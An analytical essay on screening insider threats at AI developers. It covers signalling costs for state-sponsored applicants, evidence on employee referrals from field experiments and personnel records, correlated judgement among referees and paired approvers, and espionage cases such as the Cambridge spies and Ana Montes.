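| How demanding the signal is | Cost to the honest candidate | Cost to the state | Who still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | $50,000 | $400,000 | Both |
| Five times as demanding | $250,000 | $2 million | Only the sponsored candidate |
| Twenty-six times as demanding | $1.3 million | $10.4 million | Neither |

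The honest candidate drops out once the requirement is more than four times as demanding, but the state drops out only once it is more than 25 times as demanding. Between those points, the company would screen out honest candidates and keep spies. No version of the signal can work unless a/h exceeds V/B. In the example, the sponsored candidate's costs are eight times the honest candidate's (a/h = 8), but his sponsor's stake is 50 times the honest candidate's (V/B = 50).

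The company may do better by reducing what the state can expect to gain. If the state gains the $10 million only when its agent obtains the weights, a $400,000 plan is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 4%. Limited access and two-person control could push the chance below that even if nobody identifies the agent. The state could still spread its costs by sending the same agent to apply to several developers.

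The example also leaves out the risk of prison. A state can pay an agent to accept that risk, but it can't be sure he won't confess or change sides.

### Signals that money cannot easily buy

Spence distinguished signals, which a person can alter, from indices, which they can't. Police and military service records are indices, because nobody can change what happened. He also noted that some things count as indices in practice because changing them would cost more than it would gain. For example, hardly anyone buys a house just to impress a lender, but a state might do so with $10 million at stake. A rich sponsor could therefore manipulate some facts that an employer can safely treat as fixed for ordinary applicants.

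A long history that the employer can verify should be among the harder things to fake. Ten years of real study and work, at an assumed cost to the state of $100,000 a year, comes to $1 million, which is still well below V. Time is the greater obstacle, because an intelligence service that decides today to place someone with a ten-year record in machine learning would need ten years to build that record. It can still use an agent who already works in the field, or approach a researcher who has such a record. The researcher's CV would be entirely true, and the only cost would be whatever he demands for his help. A long history therefore helps an employer rule out a hastily invented identity, but does little to show that a candidate hasn't been recruited.

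Independent witnesses also make deception harder, because the sponsor has to fool or bribe each of them, and any one might report the attempt. Suppose an applicant invents a job, and each of five people who would have worked with him has a 20% chance of exposing the lie. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 67%. But suppose he really did the job while secretly working for a government. His former colleagues will honestly describe the competent engineer they saw. If each has a 1% chance of having noticed anything wrong, the chance that at least one of the five did is about 5%.

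Referees are more useful if the employer chooses them. A candidate who chooses his own can leave out the manager who once caught him copying files, but an investigator who picks names from an old staff directory might find her.

### Why a referrer may keep doubts about loyalty to himself

An employee who refers a candidate may have little reason to share unflattering information about her. The company pays him a bonus for finding a capable colleague, and probably nothing happens if he doesn't mention that she is evasive about who paid for her studies. If he does mention it, he may lose the bonus and her friendship, and he may cast suspicion on an innocent person.

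In another invented example, an employee could earn a $5,000 bonus by recommending a friend. He thinks there is a 30% chance that she will turn out to be a weak engineer. Managers would notice nine times out of ten, and the embarrassment would cost him a promotion worth $30,000. His expected loss is $8,100, which is more than the bonus, so he doesn't recommend her. Now suppose that she is a brilliant engineer, but he sees a 1% chance that she would pass secrets to a foreign government. He would lose $1 million if that were discovered, but he puts the chance of discovery at one in ten. His expected loss is only $1,000, so he recommends her and doesn't mention his worry. If the secrets are worth $100 million to the company, its expected loss from the same 1% chance is $1 million.

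Concern for their reputation may make referrers more careful than the example allows. Spence observed that people who repeatedly return to a market have reason to build a reputation for accuracy, unlike a job seeker who appears once every few years. Employees who recommend people year after year in a field as small as frontier AI have that reason too, since investigators would ask who had recommended a suspect after an arrest. Some employees also own shares in the company. If our referrer held $10 million of them and a theft would cut their value by a tenth, the 1% risk would cost him another $10,000, which is more than the bonus. A rival's use of the stolen secrets could cause that fall in value even if nobody traced the theft.

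These are good reasons to expect some restraint, particularly from senior staff with a lot to lose. But the risk to reputation depends on detection. Without shares, the referrer in the example would hold back only if he thought the chance of discovery was above 50%. A company can expect to notice most of its weak engineers, but it can't count on noticing most competent spies.

A company could punish employees whose recommendations go badly wrong. This would make them more careful about whom they recommend, but it could also make them less willing to report problems after the hire. An employee who sees a colleague photographing a screen might hesitate to report her if he recommended her, because he would also be reporting his own mistake.

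## Field experiments and personnel records on referred workers

Companies that hire through staff referrals usually believe they get better people that way. Their records are a poor test of this, because they show only how people performed after being hired. If referrals are informative and a company uses them sensibly, it will accept referred applicants with ordinary CVs and demand more of everyone else. The two groups of hires may then do equally good work, and anyone comparing them would wrongly conclude that the referrals were worthless.

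Some economists have avoided this problem by running experiments in which they control who gets a job or what the referrer earns, but none of these experiments involved engineers or researchers. Other economists have studied personnel records, which cover longer careers and a wider range of work.

### Referrals in an online labour market

For *Why the Referential Treatment?*, Pallais and Sands (2016) hired workers themselves in 2013 through oDesk, an online marketplace where mostly American companies hired freelancers from around the world. They first hired experienced workers in the Philippines who would work for $3 an hour or less, and asked each to recommend up to three others, without paying for the recommendations. They then invited the recommended workers and a random sample of other Filipino freelancers to apply, and hired everyone who asked for $3 an hour or less. Of the referred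 workers, 68% applied, compared with 6% of the others, so referrals were at least a good way to find people who wanted the job.

The work was dull and mainly tested diligence. Every other day for 12 days, 435 workers visited a website and answered six questions about a table of airline flights. Referred workers whose friends could not see their results submitted answers on 76% of days, compared with 63% for non-referred workers. When the job ended, 95% of those referred workers and 73% of non-referred workers applied to continue.

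To test whether gratitude to a friend explained the difference, Pallais and Sands set up another firm four months later, with a different name, location and writing style, and offered work to the same 435 people without contacting the referrers. The 265 who accepted spent five days answering questions about musicians' Twitter accounts. Referred workers again submitted answers on 76% of days, 11 percentage points more often than the others, and were 20 percentage points more likely to want to continue. They had no friend at this firm to please or embarrass, so they were probably more diligent to begin with.

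An employer could not have predicted the gaps between referred and non-referred workers from their CVs. The gaps hardly changed when Pallais and Sands adjusted for experience, past earnings, test results, degrees and other details on the workers' online profiles. In the airline job, a referral helped predict a worker's performance on the last day even after Pallais and Sands adjusted for performance on the five earlier days, so a short work trial would not have fully replaced what the friend knew.

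These are differences between averages, and they predict little about any one person. At the second firm, having a referral explained only about 1% of the variation in who submitted work. Much also depended on the referrer. Workers recommended by the least diligent fifth of referrers did worse than workers with no recommendation. Close friends of the referrer looked worse on paper than more distant contacts, but did better once Pallais and Sands adjusted for that. In Safi's model, a firm could learn more from acquaintances than from friends, because friends exaggerate. The oDesk referrers had less chance to exaggerate, since they named people without rating them.

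Pallais and Sands also tested whether referrers push their friends to perform well. In the airline job, they randomly chose some referrers to receive daily reports on their recruits, and implied that the referrers' own promotion depended on the recruits' results. Many of these referrers wrote back to apologise for a missed day and promised to encourage their friends. But their recruits did not perform significantly better than those whose referrers received no reports.

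Friends worked well together in another experiment, in which 282 referrers wrote slogans for public service announcements with a series of partners. Each partner had a requirement that the other could not see, such as a three-word limit, but they could discuss the task in a chat box. Referrers and their own recruits submitted matching slogans about 71% of the time, compared with 34% when referrers worked with somebody else's recruit. These pairs of friends also met both requirements more often, about 25% of the time compared with 14%. Pallais and Sands found no sign that similarity in gender, city or past employer accounted for these differences.

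A research team would benefit from that kind of cooperation. But two-person control requires the second person to refuse when necessary, and the slogan task measured only how well friends agree.

### Whom employees recommend

An employee may know which of her friends is good at a job and still recommend someone else. Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, tested this in Kolkata, India, where 45% of the employees in their sample had helped a friend or relative get a job with their current employer. They hired people for casual work as laboratory subjects, then asked them to bring someone they knew to a later round. They told some of them that their own payment would depend on how well the person they brought did on a cognitive ability test.

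According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, the referrers with money at stake were 7 percentage points less likely to bring a relative and 8 points more likely to bring a co-worker. High-scoring referrers brought other high scorers, but only if their pay depended on it. Low scorers showed little ability to find good people.

The able referrers in Kolkata therefore had useful knowledge but used it only when they were paid to, whereas those on oDesk recommended good workers without extra pay. The most likely explanation is that the oDesk workers hoped for more work from the same firm, while the people in Kolkata were recruiting for a one-off experiment and had no reputation to protect. An engineer with years ahead of her at an AI developer is more like the oDesk workers in this respect, and she has much more to lose than they did.

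The Kolkata experiment also came closer than most to measuring honesty. In the trial's registry entry, Beaman and Magruder report that when able referrers were paid according to their recruits' performance, the people they brought were more reliable in a trust game and in a task that required effort. In the usual form of a trust game, one player hands money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to give back. The referrers' pay depended on cognitive scores, not reliability, so the result is mildly encouraging: people who pick able acquaintances seem to pick decent ones too. But the sums were small, and someone who planned to steal from an employer later would have good reason to play fairly in a game.

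Referrers also tend to recommend people like themselves, which is called homophily. Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2013), in *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, measured it during a recruitment drive in Malawi, where men and women applying for jobs as survey interviewers could each refer another candidate. Men referred few women, although they could name qualified ones when the researchers asked specifically for a female candidate. Men knew less about women's abilities and got more social benefit from recommending other men. The study also found that women referred fewer candidates who qualified for the job.

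This kind of homophily is partly a choice, so an employer can change it by asking employees to refer different people. If a company asks only for "someone good", employees will refer whoever comes to mind first or whoever will be most grateful.

On oDesk, too, referrers resembled their own recruits in gender, city, past employers and wages more than they resembled other people's recruits, and those with better CVs recommended people with better CVs. *Referral-based Job Search Networks* (Dustmann, Glitz and colleagues, 2015) cites research by Oyer and Schaefer that found law firm partners hire graduates of their own law schools far more often than chance would predict. Law firms are probably the nearest parallel to AI research, where many candidates also come from a few well-known institutions.

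Montgomery's model assumes that people know others of similar ability, and the oDesk results support a similar assumption about diligence. None of these studies tested whether honest employees recommend honest people. Someone may share a friend's university, nationality and working habits but not her loyalty to her employer.

### Choosing a reliable friend and keeping him reliable

Repaying a loan is closer to trustworthiness than filling in a questionnaire on time, because a borrower who has received the money can break the promise to repay it. For *Referrals*, Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2015) worked with a South African company that makes small loans. They designed an experiment to separate two things a referrer might do, choosing a reliable friend and pressing that friend to repay.

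The lender offered half of its clients a bonus if they referred a friend who went on to repay a loan. It offered the other half a bonus once the friend's loan was approved. After approval, it changed the terms for half of the referrers in each group, which produced four groups. Some referrers whose bonus had depended on repayment no longer needed the friend to repay, and some whose bonus had depended only on approval now had a reason to care about repayment.

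| Terms when the referrer chose a friend | Terms after approval | What the referrer had reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for repayment | Unchanged | Choose carefully and apply pressure |
| Bonus for repayment | Repayment condition removed | Choose carefully only |
| Bonus for approval | Unchanged | Neither |
| Bonus for approval | Bonus for repayment added | Apply pressure only |

Comparing the second group with the third shows whether the prospect of a repayment bonus made people choose better borrowers, because neither group had a financial reason to press the friend to repay. Comparing the third with the fourth shows the effect of pressure, because both had chosen friends under the same terms. The design can also test whether people who expect a repayment bonus choose friends who give in easily to pressure, since the bonus should then have a larger effect on those friends than on friends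 chosen under the other terms.

Pressure substantially reduced defaults. An earlier version of the paper, *You Can Pick Your Friends But You Need to Watch Them*, reports that a bonus of 100 rand, then about $12, cut the default rate by 10 percentage points from a base of 20%. Bryan and colleagues found no evidence that the bonus made people choose better borrowers, but they describe this result as an imprecisely estimated zero, so they could have missed a modest effect. Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the study, *Testing for Peer Screening and Enforcement in Microlending* (2015), concludes that a lender may get only limited information from the friends its clients choose.

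These results don't necessarily contradict the reverse pattern on oDesk, where referrers chose well and pressure had no detectable effect, because the two studies made different comparisons. Pallais and Sands compared referred workers with strangers. The South African test of choice compared two sets of referred borrowers whose referrers had faced different incentives. It could have found no difference even if both sets were much more reliable than strangers, for example because clients already recommended the most reliable person they knew.

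The pressure also differed. A referrer on oDesk had a vague prospect of promotion, while one in South Africa would get cash for a single, easily checked result. The South African referrer could also ask his friend directly whether she had paid.

An AI developer might copy this by paying referrers a bonus for every year in which their recruits cause no security incident. But the developer would also pay the bonus when a recruit's theft went undetected, and the bonus would discourage referrers from reporting their friends, much as punishing referrers for bad recommendations would.

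Peer pressure could still help with carelessness, because colleagues can see it. If a recruit leaves her laptop unlocked or discusses a training method in a cafe, the friend who recommended her is well placed to tell her to stop, and she may take it better from him than from the security department. This would not stop a recruit who is working for a foreign government, because she could correct these habits and continue spying.

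### Referral bonuses in a grocery chain

For *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?* (2019), Friebel, Heinz and colleagues ran an experiment on an existing company's hiring, whereas in the experiments described so far researchers created the jobs or studied loans. They persuaded a large grocery chain in eastern Europe to assign its 238 stores, with more than 10,000 workers, at random to one of five arrangements for 13 months. Some stores had no referral programme, some encouraged staff to refer people but offered no bonus, and the rest encouraged referrals and offered one of three bonuses. The largest bonus was worth 40% of a month's take-home pay, and all three were paid only if both the referrer and the recruit stayed for at least five months.

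Encouragement without money produced no referrals. Even the largest bonus brought in only 5% of the chain's new staff, apparently because employees had a low opinion of the jobs and hesitated to recommend them to friends. Referred workers were 40% less likely to leave than similar workers who had not been referred. This advantage shrank as the bonus rose, presumably because more money persuaded employees to recommend friends they had doubts about.

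The largest effect was on workers who had not been referred. Staff turnover fell by about 15% in stores with a referral programme, including stores where nobody referred anyone. Labour costs fell by up to 2.8%, and about 95% of that saving came from non-referred workers staying longer. Staff said in surveys that they felt respected when the company asked for their help with hiring and that they valued having a say in who they worked with.

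An AI developer could get some of this benefit without giving referred candidates any advantage, for instance by letting staff meet finalists whom recruiters had found independently. That might be better for security than the grocery chain's arrangement. The chain hired 97% of the people its staff referred, so a cashier who recommended a friend was in effect hiring her.

Friebel and colleagues list Google among the companies with formal referral programmes. They note that large American high-tech firms often promise employees that the candidates they refer will get serious consideration instead of being left in the general pile of CVs.

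If the staff who stay are honest, lower turnover would also help protect algorithmic insights, because fewer people who know them would leave.

### What personnel records show

Pallais and Sands used their airline data to show how badly ordinary company records can mislead. They simulated an employer who hires the half of applicants most likely to submit their work. If the employer sees only CVs, it hires 58% of referred applicants and 39% of the others, and the referred hires submit work on 83% of days, compared with 70% for the other hires. If the employer also knows who was referred, it hires 79% of referred applicants but only 9% of the others. Those few have excellent CVs, and the performance gap falls to 3 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

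If referred and non-referred employees perform equally well, the employer may have already used the information that referrals provide when choosing whom to hire. Equal performance therefore doesn't show that referrals are uninformative.

In *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals*, Burks, Cowgill, Hoffman and Housman (2015) studied records from nine firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. Referred applicants were more likely to receive an offer and more likely to accept it. Once hired, they performed about as well as other workers on most measures but were less likely to quit. According to Pieper, Trevor and colleagues (2017), in *Referral Hire Presence Implications for Referrer Turnover and Job Performance*, Burks and his co-authors estimated that referred workers produced 21% to 39% more profit than others. That estimate covers only call centres and trucking, where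 the researchers could calculate profit for each worker.

The high-tech results are the most relevant here because the staff did skilled technical work. Referred employees produced more patents than non-referred ones, which suggests they were more inventive, a quality AI developers want. But patents are public, so counting them doesn't measure how well an inventor keeps the company's unpublished work confidential.

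Pay is another measure of how much employers learn from referrals. Brown, Setren and Topa found that one company's referred hires started on higher pay and left less often, and that their pay advantage shrank over time. Dustmann and colleagues found the same pattern in records of every worker in the social security system in one large German metropolitan area from 1980 to 2001. By their most conservative estimates, a referral raised starting pay by 2.5% and lowered the initial probability of leaving the firm by 1.9 percentage points. Both effects faded the longer workers stayed.

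The German employment records don't show who was referred, so Dustmann and colleagues used the share of a firm's workers who belonged to the new hire's ethnic group. They reasoned that a Turkish worker, for example, is more likely to have found the job through a friend if many Turkish people already work at the firm. This is a rough proxy, since such a firm may attract Turkish workers for other reasons. They checked it against surveys that asked people directly how they had found their jobs, and the results agreed.

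Their explanation for the fading is that an employer starts with a clearer idea of what a referred worker can do, but over the next few years it learns what everyone can do, and poor matches leave whether or not they were referred. By then the early knowledge is no longer worth much. Good work does not reveal loyalty, so anything reliable that a referrer knew about a candidate's loyalty would stay valuable for much longer, though referrers may not know anything reliable about it.

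Other records show that a referral continues to matter after the hire because the referrer and the recruit affect each other. In *Toward an Understanding of the Role of Social Networks on Employees' Performance*, Castilla (2001) set out to study whether referrers train and support their recruits, and whether good employees who leave take their good recruits with them. He used records of staff hired in 1995 and 1996 at a large American bank's customer service centre. In his 2005 article, he reported that referred workers started out more productive than others, and that their performance suffered if the referrer left.

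Pieper and colleagues studied 265 employees of an American call centre who had referred someone, using two years of weekly records. These employees performed better and were less likely to quit while their recruit also worked there. Pallais and Sands mention a study by Heath in which the pay of referrers and their recruits tended to rise and fall together, as one would expect if each had a stake in the other's performance.

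When a senior researcher leaves an AI developer for a rival, several people he helped recruit may miss him, work less well and want to join him. If they do, the rival gains a team whose members remember different parts of the same project.

The evidence on referred workers' performance is mixed. Pallais and Sands cite a 1990 study of bank tellers by Gary Blau as finding that referred workers performed worse than others, while Pieper and colleagues cite it as evidence that they performed better. Dustmann and colleagues point to research by Bentolila and others in which people who found jobs through family and friends earned less. Family ties seem particularly likely to produce favours. Pallais and Sands mention work by Kramarz and Skans showing that parents' pay growth dropped sharply when their employer hired one of their children, as if the job had been part of the parent's pay.

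### What the studies measured

The experiments isolate cause and effect better than personnel records do, because incentives or programmes were assigned at random and, in the oDesk case, no employer had filtered the applicants. But the jobs were mostly simple, and some lasted only days. The oDesk referrers' previous jobs on average had lasted 81 working hours. Personnel records cover real careers, sometimes in skilled work, but researchers have to guess how much of the difference between two groups comes from the employer's own choices.

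Findings from field experiments and personnel records agree most closely on turnover, with referred workers tending to stay longer, and less closely on output. Neither source covers the kind of harm that most worries an AI developer.

| Outcome | Studies | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Pallais and Sands; Beaman and Magruder; Burks and co-authors; Castilla | Referred workers often did better, sometimes about the same; results depended on the referrer and the referrer's incentives |
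| Turnover | Friebel and colleagues; Dustmann and colleagues; Burks and co-authors; Brown, Setren and Topa | Referred workers left less often, though in Germany the difference faded |
| Pay | Dustmann and colleagues; Brown, Setren and Topa | Higher at the start, with the advantage shrinking later |
| Cost | Friebel and colleagues | Labour costs fell by up to 2.8% |
| Repayment | Bryan and colleagues | Pressure from a paid referrer halved defaults; no evidence that a repayment bonus improved the choice of borrower |
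| Theft of secrets, leaking, disloyalty | None of these | No result |

A patient spy could do well on every outcome these researchers measured. She would submit her work on time, stay for years, repay her debts and be pleasant to the person who recommended her. Good results for referred workers are therefore no evidence that referrals bring in either fewer or more spies.

### What applies to AI researchers

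The general finding that referrers know useful things about how people work probably holds for AI researchers. The patent result from high-tech firms supports this, though patents are only one measure of performance.

It is harder to say how much a developer gains from that knowledge. An oDesk profile contains little beyond past jobs, ratings and test scores, while an AI researcher may have published papers and code that an interviewer can read, so a referral could add less for a researcher. But frontier developers now do much of their best work in secret, so a former colleague may be one of the few people who can say what a candidate contributed. He may not be able to share this without breaching his duty to his old employer.

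The grocery chain's finding on bonuses may apply less strongly to AI developers. A few thousand dollars matters less to a well-paid engineer than 40% of a month's wages does to a cashier, and an engineer's professional reputation is worth more than a cashier's. The effect is still likely to run in the same direction. If a company raises its bonus until employees who had held back start recommending their friends, it should expect some of the extra candidates to be people those employees had doubts about.

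These studies are not a sound basis for estimating the chance that a referred employee will steal model weights. For example, the halving of loan defaults does not imply that a referral halves the risk of theft. The lender's clients changed their friends' behaviour after the loan was made, they were paid for doing so, and the lender could check the result. An ordinary referral programme has none of these features.

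A developer could learn more from its own records if it looked at common failings rather than espionage. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, half of them referred, and in one year 10% of the referred staff and 12% of the others fall for a fake phishing email from the security team. That is 250 people against 300. If the two groups were equally careful, a difference at least this large would arise by chance only about one time in forty. The company would still have to check that the groups do similar jobs. If it instead found one thief among the referred staff and two among the others, it would learn almost nothing about which route is safer.

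## When the people who vouch share the same judgement

Research on referred workers is mostly about what an employer can learn about one person from one recommendation, but AI developers often rely on several people at once. Four former colleagues may recommend a candidate, and after she joins, she and a second employee may have to approve a transfer of model weights together. Neither arrangement is safer than trusting one person if the people involved all go wrong for the same reason.

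Correlated judgement is the tendency of assessors to make the same mistakes because they share information, background or loyalties. If three researchers from one laboratory recommend a candidate, but all rely on what her supervisor told them, the employer has only the supervisor's opinion. Employees also tend to recommend people like themselves, so those who vouch for a candidate often resemble her and one another.

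### How much five recommendations are worth

Suppose several referees rate a candidate's trustworthiness out of ten, and each rating is the correct figure plus some error. If the errors are unrelated, the average becomes more accurate with each referee because ratings that are too high partly cancel ratings that are too low, but errors in the same direction don't cancel.

Let ρ be the correlation between any two referees' errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the referees always make the same one. With n referees whose errors are equally large, the variance of the average (a standard measure of how far it strays from the truth) is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of a single rating. With k independent referees it would be 1/k times. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

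n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five referees whose judgements have a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as about 1.7 independent referees. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 here.

| Correlation between referees | Two referees count as | Five count as | Twenty count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | None |
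| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that when someone combines estimates from sources that depend on one another, the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, looked at experts whose opinions depend on one another because they share information, as former colleagues usually do.

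The correlation also depends on what the employer asks. Five colleagues who worked with an engineer on different projects may give nearly independent opinions of her code, but their opinions of her loyalty may be almost perfectly correlated, because she hid the same thing from all of them. This can happen even if the colleagues have never met, so choosing referees from different universities doesn't solve the problem. The employer needs evidence that she didn't shape, such as a record of who paid for her studies.

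The formula applies to averages, so extra referees help somewhat more than it suggests when an employer is looking for a single warning. The five independent witnesses to an invented job each had a 20% chance of exposing the lie, and a 67% chance between them. If all five share one judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise, the combined chance falls to 44%, still more than twice the chance with one witness.

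### Paired approvers and chains of referrals

Two-person control has the same weakness. Let p be the chance that any one approver is a hostile insider. Let r be the correlation between the two approvers in this respect, so that r is 0 if one person's hostility reveals nothing about the other's. The chance that both are hostile is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

If one employee in a thousand is hostile, the chance that two employees are both hostile is one in a million if the two are independent. If the correlation between them is 0.05, the chance is about 51 in a million.

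With a correlation of 0.05, when one approver is hostile, the other has about a 5% chance of being hostile too, instead of 0.1%. Two-person control would still be about 20 times safer than relying on one approver. However, a hostile employee may be able to choose who approves her request. If 40 people have the authority to approve requests and the correlation is 0.05 for every pair, a hostile approver has on average two hostile colleagues among the other 39. If they know about one another, she can send her request to one of them.

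An honest employee who approves a friend's requests without reading them may be a greater danger than a second hostile employee. If an honest approver does this for one in ten of a trusted colleague's requests, then with p at 0.001 and r at 0.05, the chance that the requester is hostile and an honest friend approves the request unread is about 95 in a million. That is nearly twice the chance that both the requester and the approver are hostile.

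A hostile employee can also recommend other hostile people. If each hostile insider brings in m others on average, the first brings in m, those bring in m² between them, and so on. As long as m is below 1, the expected total, including the first, is

1 / (1 − m)

The expected total is 1.25 if m is 0.2, two if m is 0.5 and five if m is 0.8. If m is 1 or more, the expected total keeps growing until the company stops hiring that way or catches someone. An employee who gets five people hired over her career, each with a 10% chance of being hostile, has an m of 0.5.

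An intelligence service has a good reason to keep m low. If one agent recommends another, investigators who catch either have an obvious lead to the other. A careful service might therefore tell its agent to recommend only honest people, whose good work would improve her reputation.

All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody appears to have measured ρ, r or m at an AI developer, and a company that has never caught a hostile insider couldn't estimate r or m from its own records. We can use the history of espionage to roughly test whether the mechanisms are real, but not how large their effects are.

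### The Cambridge spies

Kim Philby, Donald Maclean, Guy Burgess, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross all studied at Cambridge and later gave British secrets to the Soviet Union. Between them they held posts in the Foreign Office, the domestic security service MI5 and the foreign intelligence service MI6. They are the standard example of what can go wrong when an institution trusts people because they come from the right social circle.

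Friendship helped Soviet recruiters. Philby, whom Soviet intelligence recruited in 1934, gave his contact the names of friends, including Burgess and Maclean. According to Times Higher Education's *Talent pool that served both sides of the iron Curtain*, the Soviets set up a serious talent-spotting programme at Cambridge in the 1930s, whereas the British services began recruiting students systematically only during the Second World War. British recruiters therefore didn't create the ring, and some of its members were already Soviet agents when they applied for government work.

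It is less clear how much personal recommendation helped them get in. Maclean and Cairncross entered the Foreign Office through its competitive examination, so a ban on personal recommendations wouldn't have stopped either of them. Philby's case fits the theory much better. In 1940 Burgess, who was already working for a branch of MI6, helped to bring him in, and a senior officer who knew Philby's father vouched for him. Burgess was a Soviet agent and the officer was loyal, but both recommended Philby. MI5 also checked its files and found nothing against him, so the records available at the time didn't expose him either.

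Trust within the circle probably did more harm after the spies were inside. Burgess and Maclean fled to Moscow in 1951, and suspicion fell on Philby, who had to leave MI6. Friends in the service defended him and later found him work in Beirut. He defected from there in 1963. Britain never prosecuted any of the five. The National Archives' *Spies*, a podcast based on intelligence files, discusses whether their social status protected them.

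Oxford graduates moved in much the same circles as Cambridge graduates and had similar access to government posts. Declassified files show that Oxford produced some Soviet spies too, but no known ring like the one at Cambridge. A trusting old boy network was therefore not enough to produce a ring. It seems to have also taken a foreign service that recruited friends through friends, and the network's trust then made those recruits harder to remove.

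The Foreign Office set up a security department only in 1946, and *The Foreign Office 'Thought Police'*, a history of that department, describes tension between its officials and the rest of the ministry. In October 1952 the minister Anthony Nutting told Parliament that the ministry filled its senior posts using confidential personal files, reports by superiors and the promotion board's personal knowledge of the officer, according to Hansard (1952), the official record of debates. All three came from inside the ministry. Nutting added that the government now also made special inquiries about people in exceptionally secret work.

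Those inquiries were part of positive vetting, which the government introduced after Burgess and Maclean fled. Under the older negative vetting, officials checked a name against MI5 and criminal records without telling the applicant. Under positive vetting, they actively inquired into the person's life. *The Secret History of UK Security Vetting from 1909 to the Present* (Gonzales, 2026), a review of Daniel Lomas's book of the same title, recounts that positive vetting extended the search from political affiliation to what officials then regarded as "character defects": money troubles, drinking and homosexuality. Burgess, a notorious drinker, would probably have failed, but a sober agent with tidy finances could have passed. The rule on homosexuality also shut out many men who had done nothing to endanger secrets.

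The people doing the vetting can share blind spots too. Lomas found a Foreign Office memo in which an official argued that a candidate with a Chinese surname would be open to Chinese influence because of their ethnicity. For decades, nationality rules kept most people of Asian, African and Caribbean descent out of sensitive posts, though the Cambridge spies had come from the officials' own social circle. Gonzales reports that as late as 2018, a parliamentary committee found that vetting officers at the intelligence agencies were disproportionately "white, male and middle-aged". An AI developer that distrusts Chinese researchers as a group and barely checks friends of its founders would repeat both mistakes.

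### Ana Montes

Ana Montes spied for Cuba throughout her 16 years as an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). In the summer of 1984, while she was working as a paralegal at the Justice Department and studying at Johns Hopkins University, a fellow student asked if she would meet some friends who needed a translator. According to the US Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), the person she met was a Cuban intelligence official, and at dinner that December she agreed without hesitation to help. She applied to the DIA the following June.

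In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Unsealed Indictment Charges Former U.S. Federal Employee with Conspiracy to Commit Espionage*, prosecutors allege that Marta Rita Velázquez, another Johns Hopkins student, built a close friendship with Montes around their shared views on Nicaragua and introduced her to the Cuban officer. They say she travelled with Montes to Cuba for training and then helped her get the DIA job. Velázquez later worked for the US Agency for International Development, where she held a Top Secret clearance. She resigned in June 2002, after press reports that Montes had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with the government.

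These remain allegations. Velázquez was living in Sweden when a court unsealed the indictment in 2013, and a Justice Department spokesman quoted by the ABA Journal said that Sweden's extradition treaty did not cover espionage, which counts as a political offence. If the allegations are true, they show why an intelligence service might let one agent help another. They also show the risk, since Cuba lost two agents after one was arrested.

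It isn't certain what help Montes had in getting the job. During plea negotiations, her lawyer offered a statement that the Cubans had specifically sent her to the DIA and helped with her application. Montes always denied that they had directed her there. She said she had contacted a Johns Hopkins graduate at the DIA, whom she hadn't known before, and that this person helped her get interviews. The graduate may well have been innocently doing a favour for someone from the same university.

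That favour helped Montes get in, but she had a good chance without it. She spoke Spanish, had studied Latin America and already had clearance for secret material from her job at the Justice Department. She had also applied elsewhere, and a research division of the Library of Congress offered her a post after she had accepted the DIA's. The recommendation therefore probably did not cause the failure. If Velázquez did what prosecutors allege, her friendship with Montes did far more to help Cuba recruit Montes than to help Montes get the DIA job.

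Later opinions of Montes are a better example of correlated judgement. Many of her former supervisors at the Justice Department called her outstanding. When investigators renewed her clearance in 1991, five co-workers and supervisors all spoke well of her. They were probably sincere, and their praise of her work was accurate, since she won awards and became one of the government's leading experts on Cuba. But all five knew her as a diligent, reserved analyst. If their errors about her loyalty had a correlation of 0.8, their five opinions were equivalent to about 1.2 independent opinions.

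Most of the evidence against her came from elsewhere. An official at the Justice Department suggested that her opposition to US policy on Nicaragua made her disloyal. In 1986 DIA security staff considered referring her case for possible dismissal during her probation, but dropped the idea after taking advice. In the 1991 review she admitted having given false information on her job application, and the official who assessed the case wrote that she seemed to twist the truth to suit herself, but she kept her clearance. Better use of independent evidence might have stopped her, though the Justice Department official's suspicion was a poor guide, since many loyal Americans opposed the same policy.

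Five years later a colleague at the DIA became suspicious of Montes. In February 1996 Cuban fighters shot down two aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group, and Montes joined the Pentagon team handling the crisis. The colleague heard that she had taken a phone call, become visibly agitated and left early. He also worried about a meeting she had arranged the day before the attack. He reported his concerns, and a DIA investigator interviewed Montes and others who knew about the meeting. Their accounts agreed with hers, and the investigator couldn't substantiate the allegation. The FBI arrested her in September 2001. A counterintelligence official told the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General that they had caught her only "because we got lucky". She left prison in January 2023, as Reuters reported in an article carried by the Center for Free Cuba's *Ana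 Belen Montes was released from federal prison tonight* (2023).

### Misconduct that spreads between colleagues

Famous spy cases can't show how often hostile people cluster, because historians write only about the rings that somebody discovered. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) draws on far more cases. It uses the employment histories of US financial advisers and customer complaints about offences such as unauthorised trading and misrepresentation.

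Dishonest advisers may work in the same office because they looked for the same kind of employer, rather than because they influence one another. To separate these explanations, Dimmock and his co-authors examined 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011, which gave many advisers new colleagues they hadn't chosen. In their illustration, two merging firms each have offices in Boston and Chicago, and only the first firm's Boston advisers have a history of fraud. After the merger, the second firm's Boston advisers work beside them, but its Chicago advisers don't. Comparing those two groups removes the effect of anything that applies to the whole firm, such as its pay scheme.

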